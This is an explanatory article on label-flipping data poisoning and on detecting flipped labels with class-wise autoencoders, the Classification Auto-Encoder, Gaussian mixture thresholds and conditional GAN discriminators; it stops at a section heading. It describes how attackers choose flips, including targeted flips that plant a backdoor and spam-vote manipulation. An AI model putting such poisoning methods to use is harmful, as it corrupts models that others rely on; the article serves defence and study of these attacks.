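# Detecting flipped training labels with autoencoders, GANs, clustering and ensembles

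## What is label flipping, and what can a defender check?

Label flipping is an attack on machine learning in which someone changes the labels of training examples but not the examples themselves. It is a form of data poisoning, which means tampering with the data a model learns from. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes work from 2011 in which Biggio and colleagues degraded support vector machines, a kind of classifier, with both random and carefully chosen flips. A defender can try to find the wrong labels before training and remove those examples. Researchers have tried autoencoders, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and clustering for this, alone and in combination.

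### How a wrong label changes what a model learns

In supervised learning, a program receives examples that each pair features (the words of an email, the pixels of a photo) with a label ("spam", "cat"). Training searches for a rule that predicts the labels from the features with as few mistakes as possible, in the hope that it will also work on new inputs. Training doesn't check whether the labels are true, so if enough of them are wrong on the right examples, the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training set will do badly on new inputs.

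Suppose a spam filter learns from 1,000 emails, 100 of which contain the phrase "wire transfer". Of those 100, 90 are spam, so a filter that follows the majority label will block emails with the phrase. If an attacker relabels 41 of the 90 as legitimate, the count becomes 49 spam to 51 legitimate, and the filter lets emails with the phrase through, including spam. The attacker has changed 4.1% of the labels without editing any emails.

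Spreading the same 41 flips at random over the 1,000 emails has almost no effect. About four of them land on "wire transfer" emails, leaving roughly 87 of those labeled spam and 13 labeled legitimate, so the filter still blocks the phrase.

The gap between random errors and chosen flips extends beyond the toy example. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) covers the theory for problems with two classes. If each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, then a rule with true error rate R disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate (1 − η)R + η(1 − R), which equals η + (1 − 2η)R. As long as η is below one half, this rate rises with R, so the best rule still has the fewest disagreements. The learner can compensate for the noise with more data. The number of examples that is enough grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², so at 20% noise it is nearly three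 times the number for almost clean labels.

Controlling the flips barely helps an adversary if chance still decides which labels are open to tampering. For a finite set of candidate rules that includes the true one, the same number of examples is still enough. The damage comes from choosing which labels to flip. In Diochnos's counterexample, inputs fall into many small groups and a rule assigns one label to each group, much as the toy filter does with its phrase. The attacker picks groups that together hold a share ε of the data and flips just over half of the labels in each, which is slightly more than ε/2 of all labels. The learner then gets all of those groups wrong. Flipping a little over 5% of the labels therefore produces an error rate of at least 10%.

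*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) tests an attack on real data in which the attacker chooses which labels to flip. Finding the best set of flips would mean searching every possible subset, so the attack is greedy. It tries flipping each label in turn, retrains the classifier each time, keeps the one flip that most raises the error on a separate validation set, and repeats. With 20% of the labels flipped, the error of a linear classifier rose by a factor of 2.8 on breast cancer data, 6.0 on handwritten 1s and 7s, and 4.5 on spam. These are worst-case figures for small problems, because the training sets had only 100 examples and the attacker knew the learning algorithm and all the training data.

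How well a model withstands flipped labels also depends on the type of classifier. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) compares malware classifiers. A multilayer perceptron, which is a plain neural network, held up very well, but two image-based networks that performed well on clean labels were fragile. Deep networks can also memorise wrong labels. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which such networks reached zero training error on completely random labels but failed on test data.

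### Flips, mistakes, and other kinds of poison

Zhao and colleagues classify poisoning attacks by what the attacker changes in the training data. In label flipping, the attacker changes only the label. With two classes, 0 and 1, a label y becomes 1 − y; with more, it becomes one of the other classes, chosen at random or deliberately. In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker keeps the label but alters the features, for example by adding faint noise to a photo. Other attackers change both the features and the label, or inject fabricated examples.

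Ordinary labelling mistakes differ from all of these because nobody intends them. Diochnos distinguishes poisoning from noise on the grounds that a poisoner has a budget fixed in advance and can choose which examples to use it on. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) instead treats human error as a special case of the attack, in which the adversary has no strategy. This view is useful for judging detectors, since a method that finds only random mistakes has handled only the easier case.

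The field uses the term "label flipping" loosely. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), also applies it to new training examples that arrive with wrong labels. For detection, the narrower meaning matters, in which existing examples are mislabeled but their features are intact. An altered or made-up image may look odd by itself, but a flipped example looks no odder than it did before. When a real photo of a dog is labeled "cat", the photo and the label are each valid, and only the pairing is wrong. A detector's success against injected samples is therefore weak evidence that it can catch flipped labels.

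### Spoiling everything, or one thing

Some attackers want to make the model worse at its whole task, which NIST calls an availability attack. NIST notes that doing this by flipping labels may require poisoning a large percentage of the samples. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual upper limit on the attacker's share at just under 30% of the data. The attack is also hard to hide because it lowers accuracy. Anyone who monitors accuracy will notice the drop, though perhaps only after paying for the training run.

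Targeted attacks aim at particular inputs and leave the rest alone, and here a few flips can go a long way. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), 48 changed labels, 0.5% of the training set, made a vehicle classifier take 95.7% of trucks for cars. Overall accuracy was 87.6% before the attack and 87.6% after it. Trucks made up about 3% of the examples, so even a classifier that gets every truck wrong loses at most three points of accuracy. (The 48 labels are less tiny than they look. They come to around a sixth of all the trucks in the training set.)

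An attacker may want to change the prediction for only one input. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, give the example of a loan applicant who wants one application approved. They define robustness as the smallest number of label changes that would let some linear classifier fit the changed labels and give the target input the attacker's chosen label. Computing that number exactly is NP-complete, so their tool finds lower and upper bounds. In one example, changing two of roughly 1,400 labels was enough that a handwritten 0 could be classified as a 4.

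Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels that their tool had picked and trained a classifier on the result, but the classifier gave the targeted digits the attacker's chosen label only about 17% of the time. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on eight of their 15 datasets, but it changed between about 13% and 32% of the labels in those eight. It was unreliable on the datasets where it needed fewer flips.

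### Who can change labels, and what the defender has

The best-documented real cases come from spam filters, because webmail providers let users vote on what is spam. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of votes at a large provider and found that spammers were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. Its clustering-based detection method found 1.1 million suspect accounts. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's filter in this way between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

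Crowd workers can also flip labels. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) notes that anonymous workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled ImageNet, a standard collection of more than 14 million images. Honest workers make so many mistakes that a colluding group could go unnoticed. The paper also considers knowledge distillation, in which a "student" model learns from labels that a "teacher" model produces, so whoever supplies the teacher controls the labels without touching the images. A company that buys labelled data similarly relies on labels that others control, as does a server in federated learning, where clients keep their data and send only model updates.

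Label flipping can also affect some newer models that are never trained on the flipped labels. Tabular foundation models use labelled rows as context when they make a prediction, and *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) includes an attack that relabels malicious rows in that context as benign.

Not every attacker can change labels. In NIST's malware example, attackers can submit files to a threat intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods assign the labels, so the attackers have to manipulate the features instead.

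A defender's options depend heavily on whether they have any trusted data, meaning examples whose labels they know to be right. Paudice and colleagues assumed a trusted set of 100 examples and used it to tune their defence. They thought this reasonable for many applications, since someone can usually check a few examples by hand before a system goes live. Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content that every new classifier must get right before launch. This tests the finished model, and it will reveal a targeted attack only if the dataset contains the kind of input under attack.

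Other work assumes the defender has much less. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026), the defender sees the training images and their labels but has no clean subset, doesn't know which classes are involved, and has no sign that an attack has happened. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* also gives the defender only the suspect dataset, and it lets the attacker change any labels, up to half of the total. A real defender won't be told how many labels are wrong either, yet Dey and Islam observe that at least one well-known detector uses that number to decide how much to delete.

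### The tools

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress an input into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and rebuild the input from that code. The distance between the input and the rebuilt version is the reconstruction error. Because the code is too short to hold everything, the network tends to learn to rebuild what is common in its training data and do poorly on the rest. A large reconstruction error therefore suggests that an example is unusual.

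A GAN consists of two networks that improve by training against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial samples, and the discriminator, which is trained on both real and artificial samples, scores how real a sample looks. (In a Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator is usually called the critic.) After training, a defender can use the discriminator's scores, or use the generator to make extra samples to compare with the suspect data.

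Clustering groups examples by similarity, without using their labels. K-means, a common method, assigns every example to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. A Gaussian mixture model represents the data as a mix of bell curves and gives each example a probability of belonging to each curve. The defender can then check each cluster for labels that don't fit, such as an example labelled "cat" in a cluster full of dogs.

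"Ensemble" can mean two things. In a detector ensemble, several detectors score or vote on each example, and the defender uses the combined result to choose which examples to remove before training. In a partition ensemble, the defender keeps all the examples, splits them into separate parts, trains one classifier on each part, and takes a majority vote of the classifiers' predictions, so each flipped label can affect only one classifier.

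### Scoring a detector

Suppose an attacker flips 1,500 labels (3%) in a training set of 50,000 examples. A detector catches 90% of the flips and wrongly flags 5% of the clean examples. The defender discards every flagged example.

| | Discarded | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Correct labels | 2,425 | 46,075 | 48,500 |
| Total | 3,775 | 46,225 | 50,000 |

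Recall is the share of the poison that the detector catches, here 1,350 out of 1,500, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are poison, here 1,350 out of 3,775, or about 36%. Nearly two thirds of the examples the defender discards are therefore clean. Precision is low mainly because clean examples outnumber flipped ones by more than 30 to 1, so wrongly flagging just 5% of them produces 2,425 false positives. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of them is low. Here it is about 0.51.

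Filtering lowers the share of wrong labels in the training set from 3% to about 0.3%, but it also discards 5% of the correctly labeled examples. That may be a good trade for someone with plenty of photos. It looks worse if the discarded examples are mostly rare cases, or if the 150 remaining flipped labels are enough for a targeted attack.

All three of these numbers depend on the threshold the defender sets for flagging, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped example scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. If one flipped and one clean example are drawn at random, the detector flags only the flipped one 85.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.95) and only the clean one 0.5% of the time (0.10 × 0.05). The table doesn't give the exact AUROC, but it must therefore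 lie between 0.855 and 0.995. Most people would call any value in that range good, even though most of the examples this detector flags are clean.

Dey and Islam ran a real version of this example, with 1,500 flipped labels among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes. The flips were meant to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. To catch 1,350 of the flipped labels, one of their detectors discarded only 69 good images when the attack aimed to turn trucks into deer, and 2,082 when it aimed to turn dogs into cats. A method that needs less computation, which flags the examples that a trained model fits worst, had to discard 14,382 good images in the truck case and 29,393 in the dog case, which was about 61% of all the good data. Its AUROC of 0.893 in the truck case looks good, but its precision at 90% recall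 was under 9%.

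## Can an autoencoder detect a flipped label?

An ordinary autoencoder cannot detect a flipped label. Its reconstruction error, ‖x − x′‖, depends only on the features x and their reconstruction x′, so flipping the label does not change the score. Retraining on the attacked data doesn't help, because the autoencoder trains only on features. With the same random seed, training would produce the same autoencoder with or without the flipped labels.

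A suspicion score that depends only on the features does not change when a label is flipped. If an attacker flips labels at random, the flipped examples are a random sample of the dataset, so their scores follow the same distribution as the rest. The AUROC is then 0.5, however well the autoencoder reconstructs images.

The AUROC can move away from 0.5 if the attacker prefers certain examples. Suppose the attacker flips 10% of the labels, all among the 20% of examples that the autoencoder rebuilds worst. A flipped example then scores higher than every clean example in the other 80% of the data and about half of the clean ones in its own fifth, which gives an AUROC of about 0.94. This high value comes from the attacker's choice of examples, since the autoencoder would have flagged the same ones if their labels had been left alone. Half of the examples in that worst fifth still have correct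 labels. If the attacker flipped the best-rebuilt examples instead, the AUROC would fall to about 0.06.

Some published results on "poisoning" have no bearing on flipped labels. In *Denoising Autoencoder-based Defensive Distillation as an Adversarial Robustness Algorithm*, Badjie, Cecílio and Casimiro (2023) poisoned a set of road-sign photos by adding faint, calculated noise to the pixels, then discarded images with a high reconstruction error. This poisoning changed only the features. *Learning from Noisy Web Data with Category-level Supervision* (2018) distinguishes web photos that belong to none of the training categories from those that belong to a different category from their label. Reconstruction error may catch the first kind, since the photo itself doesn't belong in the training set. A flipped label is an error of the second kind, which the 2018 method doesn't handle separately.

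### Bringing the label in

One remedy is to train a separate autoencoder for each class. Marks, Griffin and Corso (2024), in *Class-wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty And Detect Label Mistakes*, turn each image into a list of numbers with CLIP, a large pretrained image model, and then train a very small autoencoder on the images that carry each label. They score an image with a ratio:

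χ = (error from the assigned class's autoencoder) / (smallest error from any other class's autoencoder)

Suppose the "cat" autoencoder rebuilds a photo of a cat with an error of 0.30, the "dog" autoencoder with an error of 0.42, and the others with larger errors. With the label "cat", the ratio χ is 0.30/0.42, or 0.71. If an attacker changes the label to "dog", χ becomes 0.42/0.30, or 1.40. The errors stay the same, but the label determines which one is the numerator. χ is therefore a label-aware score, meaning it depends on both the features and the assigned label.

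The defender still needs a cutoff for χ. Marks and colleagues first estimate the share of wrong labels, η. They divide each example's error under its assigned class by its average error under the other classes, and call the mean of this ratio χ₀. They then replace the numerator with the error under the best-fitting class and call the new mean χ_rand. The estimate is η ≈ (χ₀ − χ_rand)/(1 − χ_rand), so values of 0.73 and 0.70 would give an estimate of 10% wrong labels. The cutoff is 1.01 × χ₀^(−1.5/(1 + 13.8η)), which here is about 1.23, so the mislabelled cat, at 1.40, is above it. The method doesn't require trusted data, although its three constants are ones that worked well in experiments where the researchers knew which labels were wrong.

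In those experiments, Marks and colleagues corrupted up to 30% of the labels in standard image datasets, including some with 100 classes or more. When the wrong labels were random, or always moved an example to the next class on the list, their method matched or beat other detectors that used the same CLIP features. One of these was confident learning, which trains a classifier and flags labels that don't fit its predicted probabilities. Confident learning did better when each wrong label was the one a trained classifier rated most plausible. If huskies are labelled as wolves, for example, the "wolf" autoencoder trains on them and gets better at rebuilding them. Mistakes by human annotators had nearly the same effect. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed would presumably pick plausible labels too, so the results for random flips probably overstate how well the method would detect an attack.

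Another remedy is to feed the label to the autoencoder as an extra input. *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise* (2021) describes a conditional variational autoencoder, in which the class goes into the encoder with the image and into the decoder with the latent code. The encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs a probability distribution over codes rather than a single code. Given a photo of a cat and the label "dog", the decoder should make the rebuilt image more like a dog, which would raise the error. But if the latent code holds enough detail about the cat, the decoder can rebuild the photo well whatever the label. The paper used the design to detect images altered to fool a trained classifier, and took the class from that classifier's output, so it doesn't show how well the design would detect flipped labels.

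A defender can also cluster the latent codes within each class, as *Detecting Poisoning Attacks against Speech Datasets using Variational Autoencoders* (2023) does for audio, or apply the autoencoder to a trained classifier's activations instead of the training data. El Moadine, Coatrieux and Bellafqira (2023), in *Poisoning-Attack Detection Using an Auto-encoder for Deep Learning Models*, consider a model owner who lets other people train the model further on their own data and send it back. Their autoencoder learns the normal activations of the classifier's second-to-last layer. Training on flipped labels changes the classifier's weights, which can alter these activations, and unusual reconstruction errors then indicate a poisoned model. The method flags the whole model, so the defender still has to find the bad examples.

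### The Classification Auto-Encoder

Razmi and Xiong (2021), in *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks*, attached a classifier to the latent code. In their Classification Auto-Encoder (CAE), an encoder compresses an image into a latent code z, a decoder rebuilds the image from z, and a small classifier predicts the label from z. All three train together to minimise the sum over the training examples of

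RE(x) + L(x, y)

RE is the reconstruction error. L is the classifier's cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives the assigned label. L is near zero when that probability is near 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Earlier designs trained the encoder and decoder first and added a classifier afterwards. Training all three together forces z to hold the information needed for both reconstruction and classification.

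After training, the detector gives each example a weighted sum of the two:

Error = a × RE + (1 − a) × L

CAE is meant for defenders who have clean data to train it on. If the training data is contaminated, the classifier will eventually memorise the flipped labels too, and L will become small for the very examples it should help detect. Razmi and Xiong address this with early stopping. A network tends to learn the patterns of the majority before it memorises the exceptions, so for a while the classifier has learned what a 4 looks like but hasn't yet memorised that one particular 4 is labelled "0".

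Stopping early leaves the decoder undertrained, because learning to rebuild images takes longer than learning to tell two classes apart. The enhanced version, CAE+, therefore adds a second autoencoder that has no classifier and can train for longer. Razmi and Xiong trained CAE for 100 passes through the data and the second autoencoder for 300. The error formula stays the same, except that RE now comes from the second autoencoder, while L still comes from CAE's classifier.

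As an example, an invented image of a 4 has a reconstruction error of 0.10. The classifier gives the label "4" a probability of 0.98 and the label "0" a probability of 0.02. The table uses a = 0.66, the weight Razmi and Xiong chose.

| Label on the image | Probability of that label | 0.66 × RE | 0.34 × L | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4" (correct) | 0.98 | 0.066 | 0.007 | 0.073 |
| "0" (flipped) | 0.02 | 0.066 | 1.330 | 1.396 |
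| "0" (flipped and memorised) | 0.90 | 0.066 | 0.036 | 0.102 |

Flipping the label multiplies the error by about 19, and all of the increase comes from the classifier. If training continues until the classifier gives the false label a probability of 0.90, the mislabeled image scores about as low as a clean one (last row).

### Letting a mixture model set the threshold

Once every example has a score, the defender has to decide which scores are too high. A simple rule is to remove the K examples with the highest scores, where K is a guess at how many are poisoned. A wrong guess either leaves poisoned examples in the data or removes good ones.

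Razmi and Xiong instead fit a Gaussian mixture model to the scores, with one bell curve for the clean examples and one for the poisoned ones. Each curve has a weight π (its share of the examples), a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If the subscript 0 stands for clean and 1 for poisoned, the probability that an example with error e belongs to the poisoned group is

P(poisoned | e) = π₁N(e; μ₁, σ₁²) / [π₀N(e; μ₀, σ₀²) + π₁N(e; μ₁, σ₁²)]

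where N is the height of the bell curve at e. The fitting procedure, called expectation–maximisation, computes these probabilities from a first guess at the curves. It then re-estimates each curve from the examples, weighted by their probabilities, and repeats both steps until the curves settle.

Suppose the fit produces a clean curve with weight 0.9, mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.10, and a poisoned curve with weight 0.1, mean 1.30 and standard deviation 0.40. The probability of belonging to the poisoned group is almost 1 for the flipped 4, which has an error of 1.396, and about 0.0003 for the correctly labelled 4. For an example with an error of 0.5, it is 0.92. The two groups are equally likely at an error of about 0.44, and this threshold comes from the fit, so the defender doesn't have to choose it.

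The technique comes from research on ordinary labelling mistakes, where the score is usually a classifier's loss. *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (2019) fitted two-part mixtures to the losses and found that beta distributions, which can be skewed, fit better than normal distributions. With 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels corrupted, the beta mixture raised the AUROC by around 5 points. *DivideMix* (2020) returned to normal distributions, which it found more flexible in fitting peaks of different sharpness. It trains two networks and uses each to sort the data for the other, because a network that selects its own training examples tends to reinforce its own mistakes.

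The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that the average of these probabilities over the dataset also estimates the share of wrong labels.

### The experiments on CAE+

All of Razmi and Xiong's tasks had two classes. They used 4 versus 0 and 9 versus 8 from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They also used sandals versus sneakers and tops versus trousers from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and airplanes versus automobiles from CIFAR-10. The attacked model was always a support vector machine (SVM), which they chose because SVMs are highly vulnerable to poisoning.

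The experiments simulated a model owner who retrains as new data arrives in 60 batches, each with 100 examples for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. The attacker added poisoned examples to the training part of every batch, up to 10 for every 100 clean ones, or up to 30 in a stress test on CIFAR-10. The detector trained on the contaminated data from 50 batches, and the results are averaged over the other 10.

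There were four attacks. The flipping attack used real images with the wrong label. The "optimal" attack changed the label and adjusted the pixels to do as much damage as possible. The "semi-optimal" attack adjusted the pixels but kept the label. The mixed attack used equal parts of the other three.

On the 4-versus-0 task, the flipped images had about the same reconstruction errors as the clean ones but much higher classification losses. CAE+ reached an F1-score of nearly 1 against flips when a batch had 10 poisoned examples and K, the guessed number of them, was also 10. The score dropped when K was too high or too low. The mixture model, which doesn't require a guess, came very close to the best result. F1 was lower for semi-optimal attacks, mainly because many of those poisoned images had hardly changed. Because the changes were so small, these images also did little harm.

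To see what each part contributes, Razmi and Xiong also tested the plain autoencoder and the original CAE separately, training both on data that was 10% poisoned. The plain autoencoder detected semi-optimal attacks and, less well, optimal ones, but it missed the flipped labels. CAE failed on the semi-optimal attacks, and CAE+ had the best average performance.

They also compared CAE+ with two other detectors. MagNet is an autoencoder built to catch doctored inputs to a trained classifier, and they retrained it on the contaminated data. The other detector removes examples that are far from their class average. On the 4-versus-0 task, where a clean SVM gets 99%, filtering with CAE+ restored accuracy to almost that level against every attack. MagNet failed on the flips, but did much better with its optional second stage, which replaces each surviving image with an autoencoder's reconstruction.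 The class-average method wrongly removed many clean examples but still recovered some of the lost accuracy, because leftover poison lowers an SVM's accuracy more than losing a few good examples does. Results on the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 tasks were similar.

In a last experiment, Razmi and Xiong tested how much clean data would help. They trained a CAE on clean data for 300 passes and found that it was good enough without the second autoencoder. Both versions beat the class-average method on all four MNIST and Fashion-MNIST tasks, most clearly against optimal attacks.

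### Is it the autoencoder that catches the flips?

An autoencoder probably can't detect a flipped label. The reconstruction term in CAE+ doesn't use the label, so against random flips it can only add noise to the score. Razmi and Xiong's results for different weights fit this, because the classification loss mattered more against flips. The decoder might still help indirectly by shaping the latent code that the classifier uses, but Razmi and Xiong didn't test a plain classifier without a decoder, so this is unknown. The autoencoder clearly helps against attacks that alter pixels, but a defender worried only about flips might do just as well with an ordinary classifier and early stopping.

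The weight a = 0.66 has a similar problem. Razmi and Xiong plotted the F1-score against a for all four attacks and chose a value that gave a good score on every one. This required knowing which examples were poisoned, which a real defender doesn't know, so "no prior knowledge of the attack" slightly overstates the method's independence. For obvious flips, the exact weight matters little. In the example of the 4, raising a to 0.9 would still leave the flipped image with five times the error of the clean one. The weight matters more when the classifier is less confident.

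The choice of baselines also favours CAE+. MagNet never uses the assigned label, so it was bound to miss flips. A fairer baseline would have been the defence that Paudice and colleagues designed against this attack. Their defence relabels an example when most of its nearest neighbours have a different label. Razmi and Xiong discuss it but did not compare CAE+ with it.

Testing a filter on SVMs makes its benefit look larger than it would for some other models. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) flipped 5% of the labels in MNIST and measured how much accuracy different models lost. A linear SVM lost 2.75 percentage points and a logistic regression lost 2.4. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost only about half a point, so a good filter would have had much less accuracy to restore.

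I would worry most about the number of classes.

The digits 4 and 0 are easy to tell apart, so a correct label almost always gets a high probability and a false one stands out. With 100 classes, some of them similar, a classifier may give the right label a probability of only 0.3. The loss is then 1.2, well within the range where flipped labels would fall. Razmi and Xiong write that their method works for any victim model, including neural networks, but in their conclusion they leave tasks with many classes and models with non-convex losses, such as neural networks, to future work.

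### Clean datasets, many classes and neural networks

A two-part mixture will normally split the data into two groups, even if nobody has attacked the dataset. The second bell curve then fits the examples with the highest errors, which are unusual but correctly labelled. If it covers 10% of the data, the defender discards that 10%, including rare cases that the model may need most.

Some recent detectors add a third bell curve for borderline cases. *Reliable Mislabel Detection for Video Capsule Endoscopy Data* (2026) uses one curve each for correct, difficult and wrong labels. *LiNC* (2026), which repairs suspect labels during training, similarly fits three curves to a trust value learned for each example. In its early experiments, a mixture of two curves changed many labels that were already right, and adding a third gave more stable results. The third curve protects borderline cases, but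 the model still marks one group as "noisy" even when no labels are wrong.

A better safeguard is to check whether there are two groups at all. *CuBAS* (2026), a method for choosing which training examples to use, faces the same difficulty with another automatic splitting rule, and tests the split with a statistic called Ashman's D:

D = √2 × |μ₁ − μ₀| / √(σ₀² + σ₁²)

A D of 2 or more conventionally counts as a real separation, and *CuBAS* uses a threshold of 2.6 to be safe. The invented curves from the CAE+ example give a D of 4.1. If a clean dataset produced curves with means of 0.08 and 0.20 and standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.10, D would be 1.5, and the defender would remove nothing. This test would be easy to add to CAE+.

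*MANTRA* (Zhao, Fard and Wu, 2025) instead uses the data to choose the number of curves. It picks the model with the lowest Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which equals −2 ln(likelihood) + k ln(n) for a model with k parameters and n examples. An extra curve therefore has to improve the fit by enough to offset the penalty for its parameters. Going from one bell curve to two adds three parameters, so with 5,500 examples the average log-likelihood has to rise by only about 0.002 per example. Errors in a clean dataset are usually lopsided, and a second curve can improve the fit that much just by describing the long tail.

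*A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2021) uses BIC differently and includes a test on data that had not been attacked. The method fits a separate mixture to the emails in each class (spam and legitimate) and removes those that fit the other class better. In principle it can conclude that there is no poison, but on about 17,500 emails with no attack it removed 1.8%, so by its own rule it wrongly classed the dataset as poisoned. An SVM trained on the remaining emails scored 96.8%, up from 95.2%, perhaps because some of the removed emails really were mislabelled or odd.

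Work from 2025 and 2026 also extends to neural networks and more classes, mostly using classifiers without an autoencoder. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) compares confident learning with an audit of a single trained model, which takes less compute. On CIFAR-10, both methods had AUROCs between about 0.96 and 0.998 across several kinds of human and random error. On clean CIFAR-10, they flagged 0.3% and 0.2% of the examples, respectively. With 100 classes and labels from human annotators, their AUROCs were 0.925 and 0.912, but they estimated the share of wrong labels at 34.7% and 19.2%, when it was actually 41.3%.

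These numbers come from mistakes and random noise, so they don't measure what a deliberate attacker could do, but they do set a standard that an autoencoder would have to beat. A direct comparison is hard to find, partly because *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) leaves out any method that needs a special training procedure, including CAE+.

*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) uses a code that reflects the labels, similar to Razmi and Xiong's. It trains an ordinary image classifier on the noisy labels, compresses the network's internal representation of each image, and looks for outliers under a Gaussian model. It finds more of the wrong labels than confident learning does. *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (2026) addresses deliberate label flips against a neural network that recognises people's activities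 from radar signals. Its defence trains first on the examples whose labels look trustworthy.

All the loss-based methods assume that wrong labels produce visibly higher losses, which may not hold for every large model. In *MANTRA*, Zhao, Fard and Wu trained five models of computer code on data with up to 15% random label errors. The losses of clean and corrupted examples separated well in the two smaller models and in CodeLlama, which has 7 billion parameters. The gap was less pronounced in StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder, which are about the same size as CodeLlama, and this makes it harder for a mixture model to tell clean examples from corrupted ones.

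## How can a GAN be used to detect wrong labels?

A defender can use a GAN's discriminator to check labels only if the discriminator's score depends on the label. An ordinary discriminator's score, like an autoencoder's reconstruction error, depends only on the features. Researchers therefore either train a separate GAN for each class or give the discriminator the label as an extra input. The main methods of both kinds need trusted data, because a GAN trained on flipped labels learns to reproduce them.

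### The GAN objective

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced GANs with this objective:

min_G max_D V(D, G) = E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here z is a list of random numbers and G(z) is the sample the generator makes from it. D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real, and E stands for an average. The first term is highest when the discriminator gives real examples probabilities near 1, and the second is highest when it gives generated ones probabilities near 0. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise the sum and adjusting the generator to lower it.

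For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data(x) and p_g(x) are the densities of x among real and generated samples. If a certain kind of image is three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output, its score is 0.75.

The discriminator's score is not quite suited to detecting poisoned samples. If the generator becomes perfect, the densities of real and generated data are equal and every input scores 0.5, so the discriminator is useful for detection only while the generator still makes mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues also point out that the discriminator need not be defined for inputs that are neither real nor generated. A trained network still scores such inputs, which may well include poisoned samples, but the training objective doesn't determine the score.

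### Giving the discriminator the label

In a conditional GAN, both networks receive the label y. The generator makes a sample for a requested class, and the discriminator scores the pair:

V(D, G) = E_(x,y)[log D(x, y)] + E_(z,y)[log(1 − D(G(z, y), y))]

According to *How well do generative models solve inverse problems?* (2026), a discriminator of this kind evaluates whether a sample is realistic and whether it fits the label. It is meant to do both, but the training objective doesn't guarantee that it will.

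Miyato and Koyama (2018), in *cGANs with Projection Discriminator*, split the ideal score into two parts. If q stands for the real data and p for the generator's output, the ideal score before conversion to a probability is

f*(x, y) = log[q(y|x) / p(y|x)] + log[q(x) / p(x)]

Flipping a label changes only the first part. Suppose real photos like a certain cat photo are labeled "cat" 99% of the time and "dog" 1% of the time, while similar photos from the generator are labeled "dog" 10% of the time. If the second part is zero, the ideal discriminator gives the photo 0.52 with the label "cat" (0.99/1.89) and 0.09 with the label "dog" (0.01/0.11), so the flip is easy to detect.

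If the generator improves until it also gets the label right 99% of the time, the right and wrong labels both score 0.5, so the scores no longer reveal the flip. If it improves further, to 99.9%, the wrong label scores higher than the right one. The ideal conditional discriminator therefore detects the label errors that the generator makes, which may have little in common with the errors an attacker introduces.

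Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis*, ran into a version of this problem when they trained a GAN to draw birds and flowers from written descriptions. Their discriminator was training on real images with matching text and on generated images with arbitrary text. It never got a real image with the wrong text. They added such pairs as a third kind of input and trained the discriminator to score them as fake:

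log D(real image, right text) + ½[log(1 − D(real image, wrong text)) + log(1 − D(generated image, right text))]

The same change would help with class labels. If there were ten equally common classes, the wrong labels were drawn at random and the generator were perfect, the ideal score for the cat photo would be about 0.65 with the right label and 0.15 with the wrong one. *Adversarial Learning of Label Dependency* (2018) uses a similar fix for images that each have a set of labels.

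Experiments confirm that a plain conditional discriminator can ignore the condition. Boulahbal, Voicila and Comport (2021) found in *Are conditional GANs explicitly conditional?* that such a discriminator doesn't automatically learn whether its two inputs belong together. *On depth prediction for autonomous driving using self-supervised learning* (2024) describes a test on 500 street scenes, in which a classic conditional discriminator accepted real but mismatched pairs as genuine. The conditions in that test were maps of the objects in each scene rather than single class labels, so the failure may be less severe for a dataset like MNIST.

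### How De-Pois works

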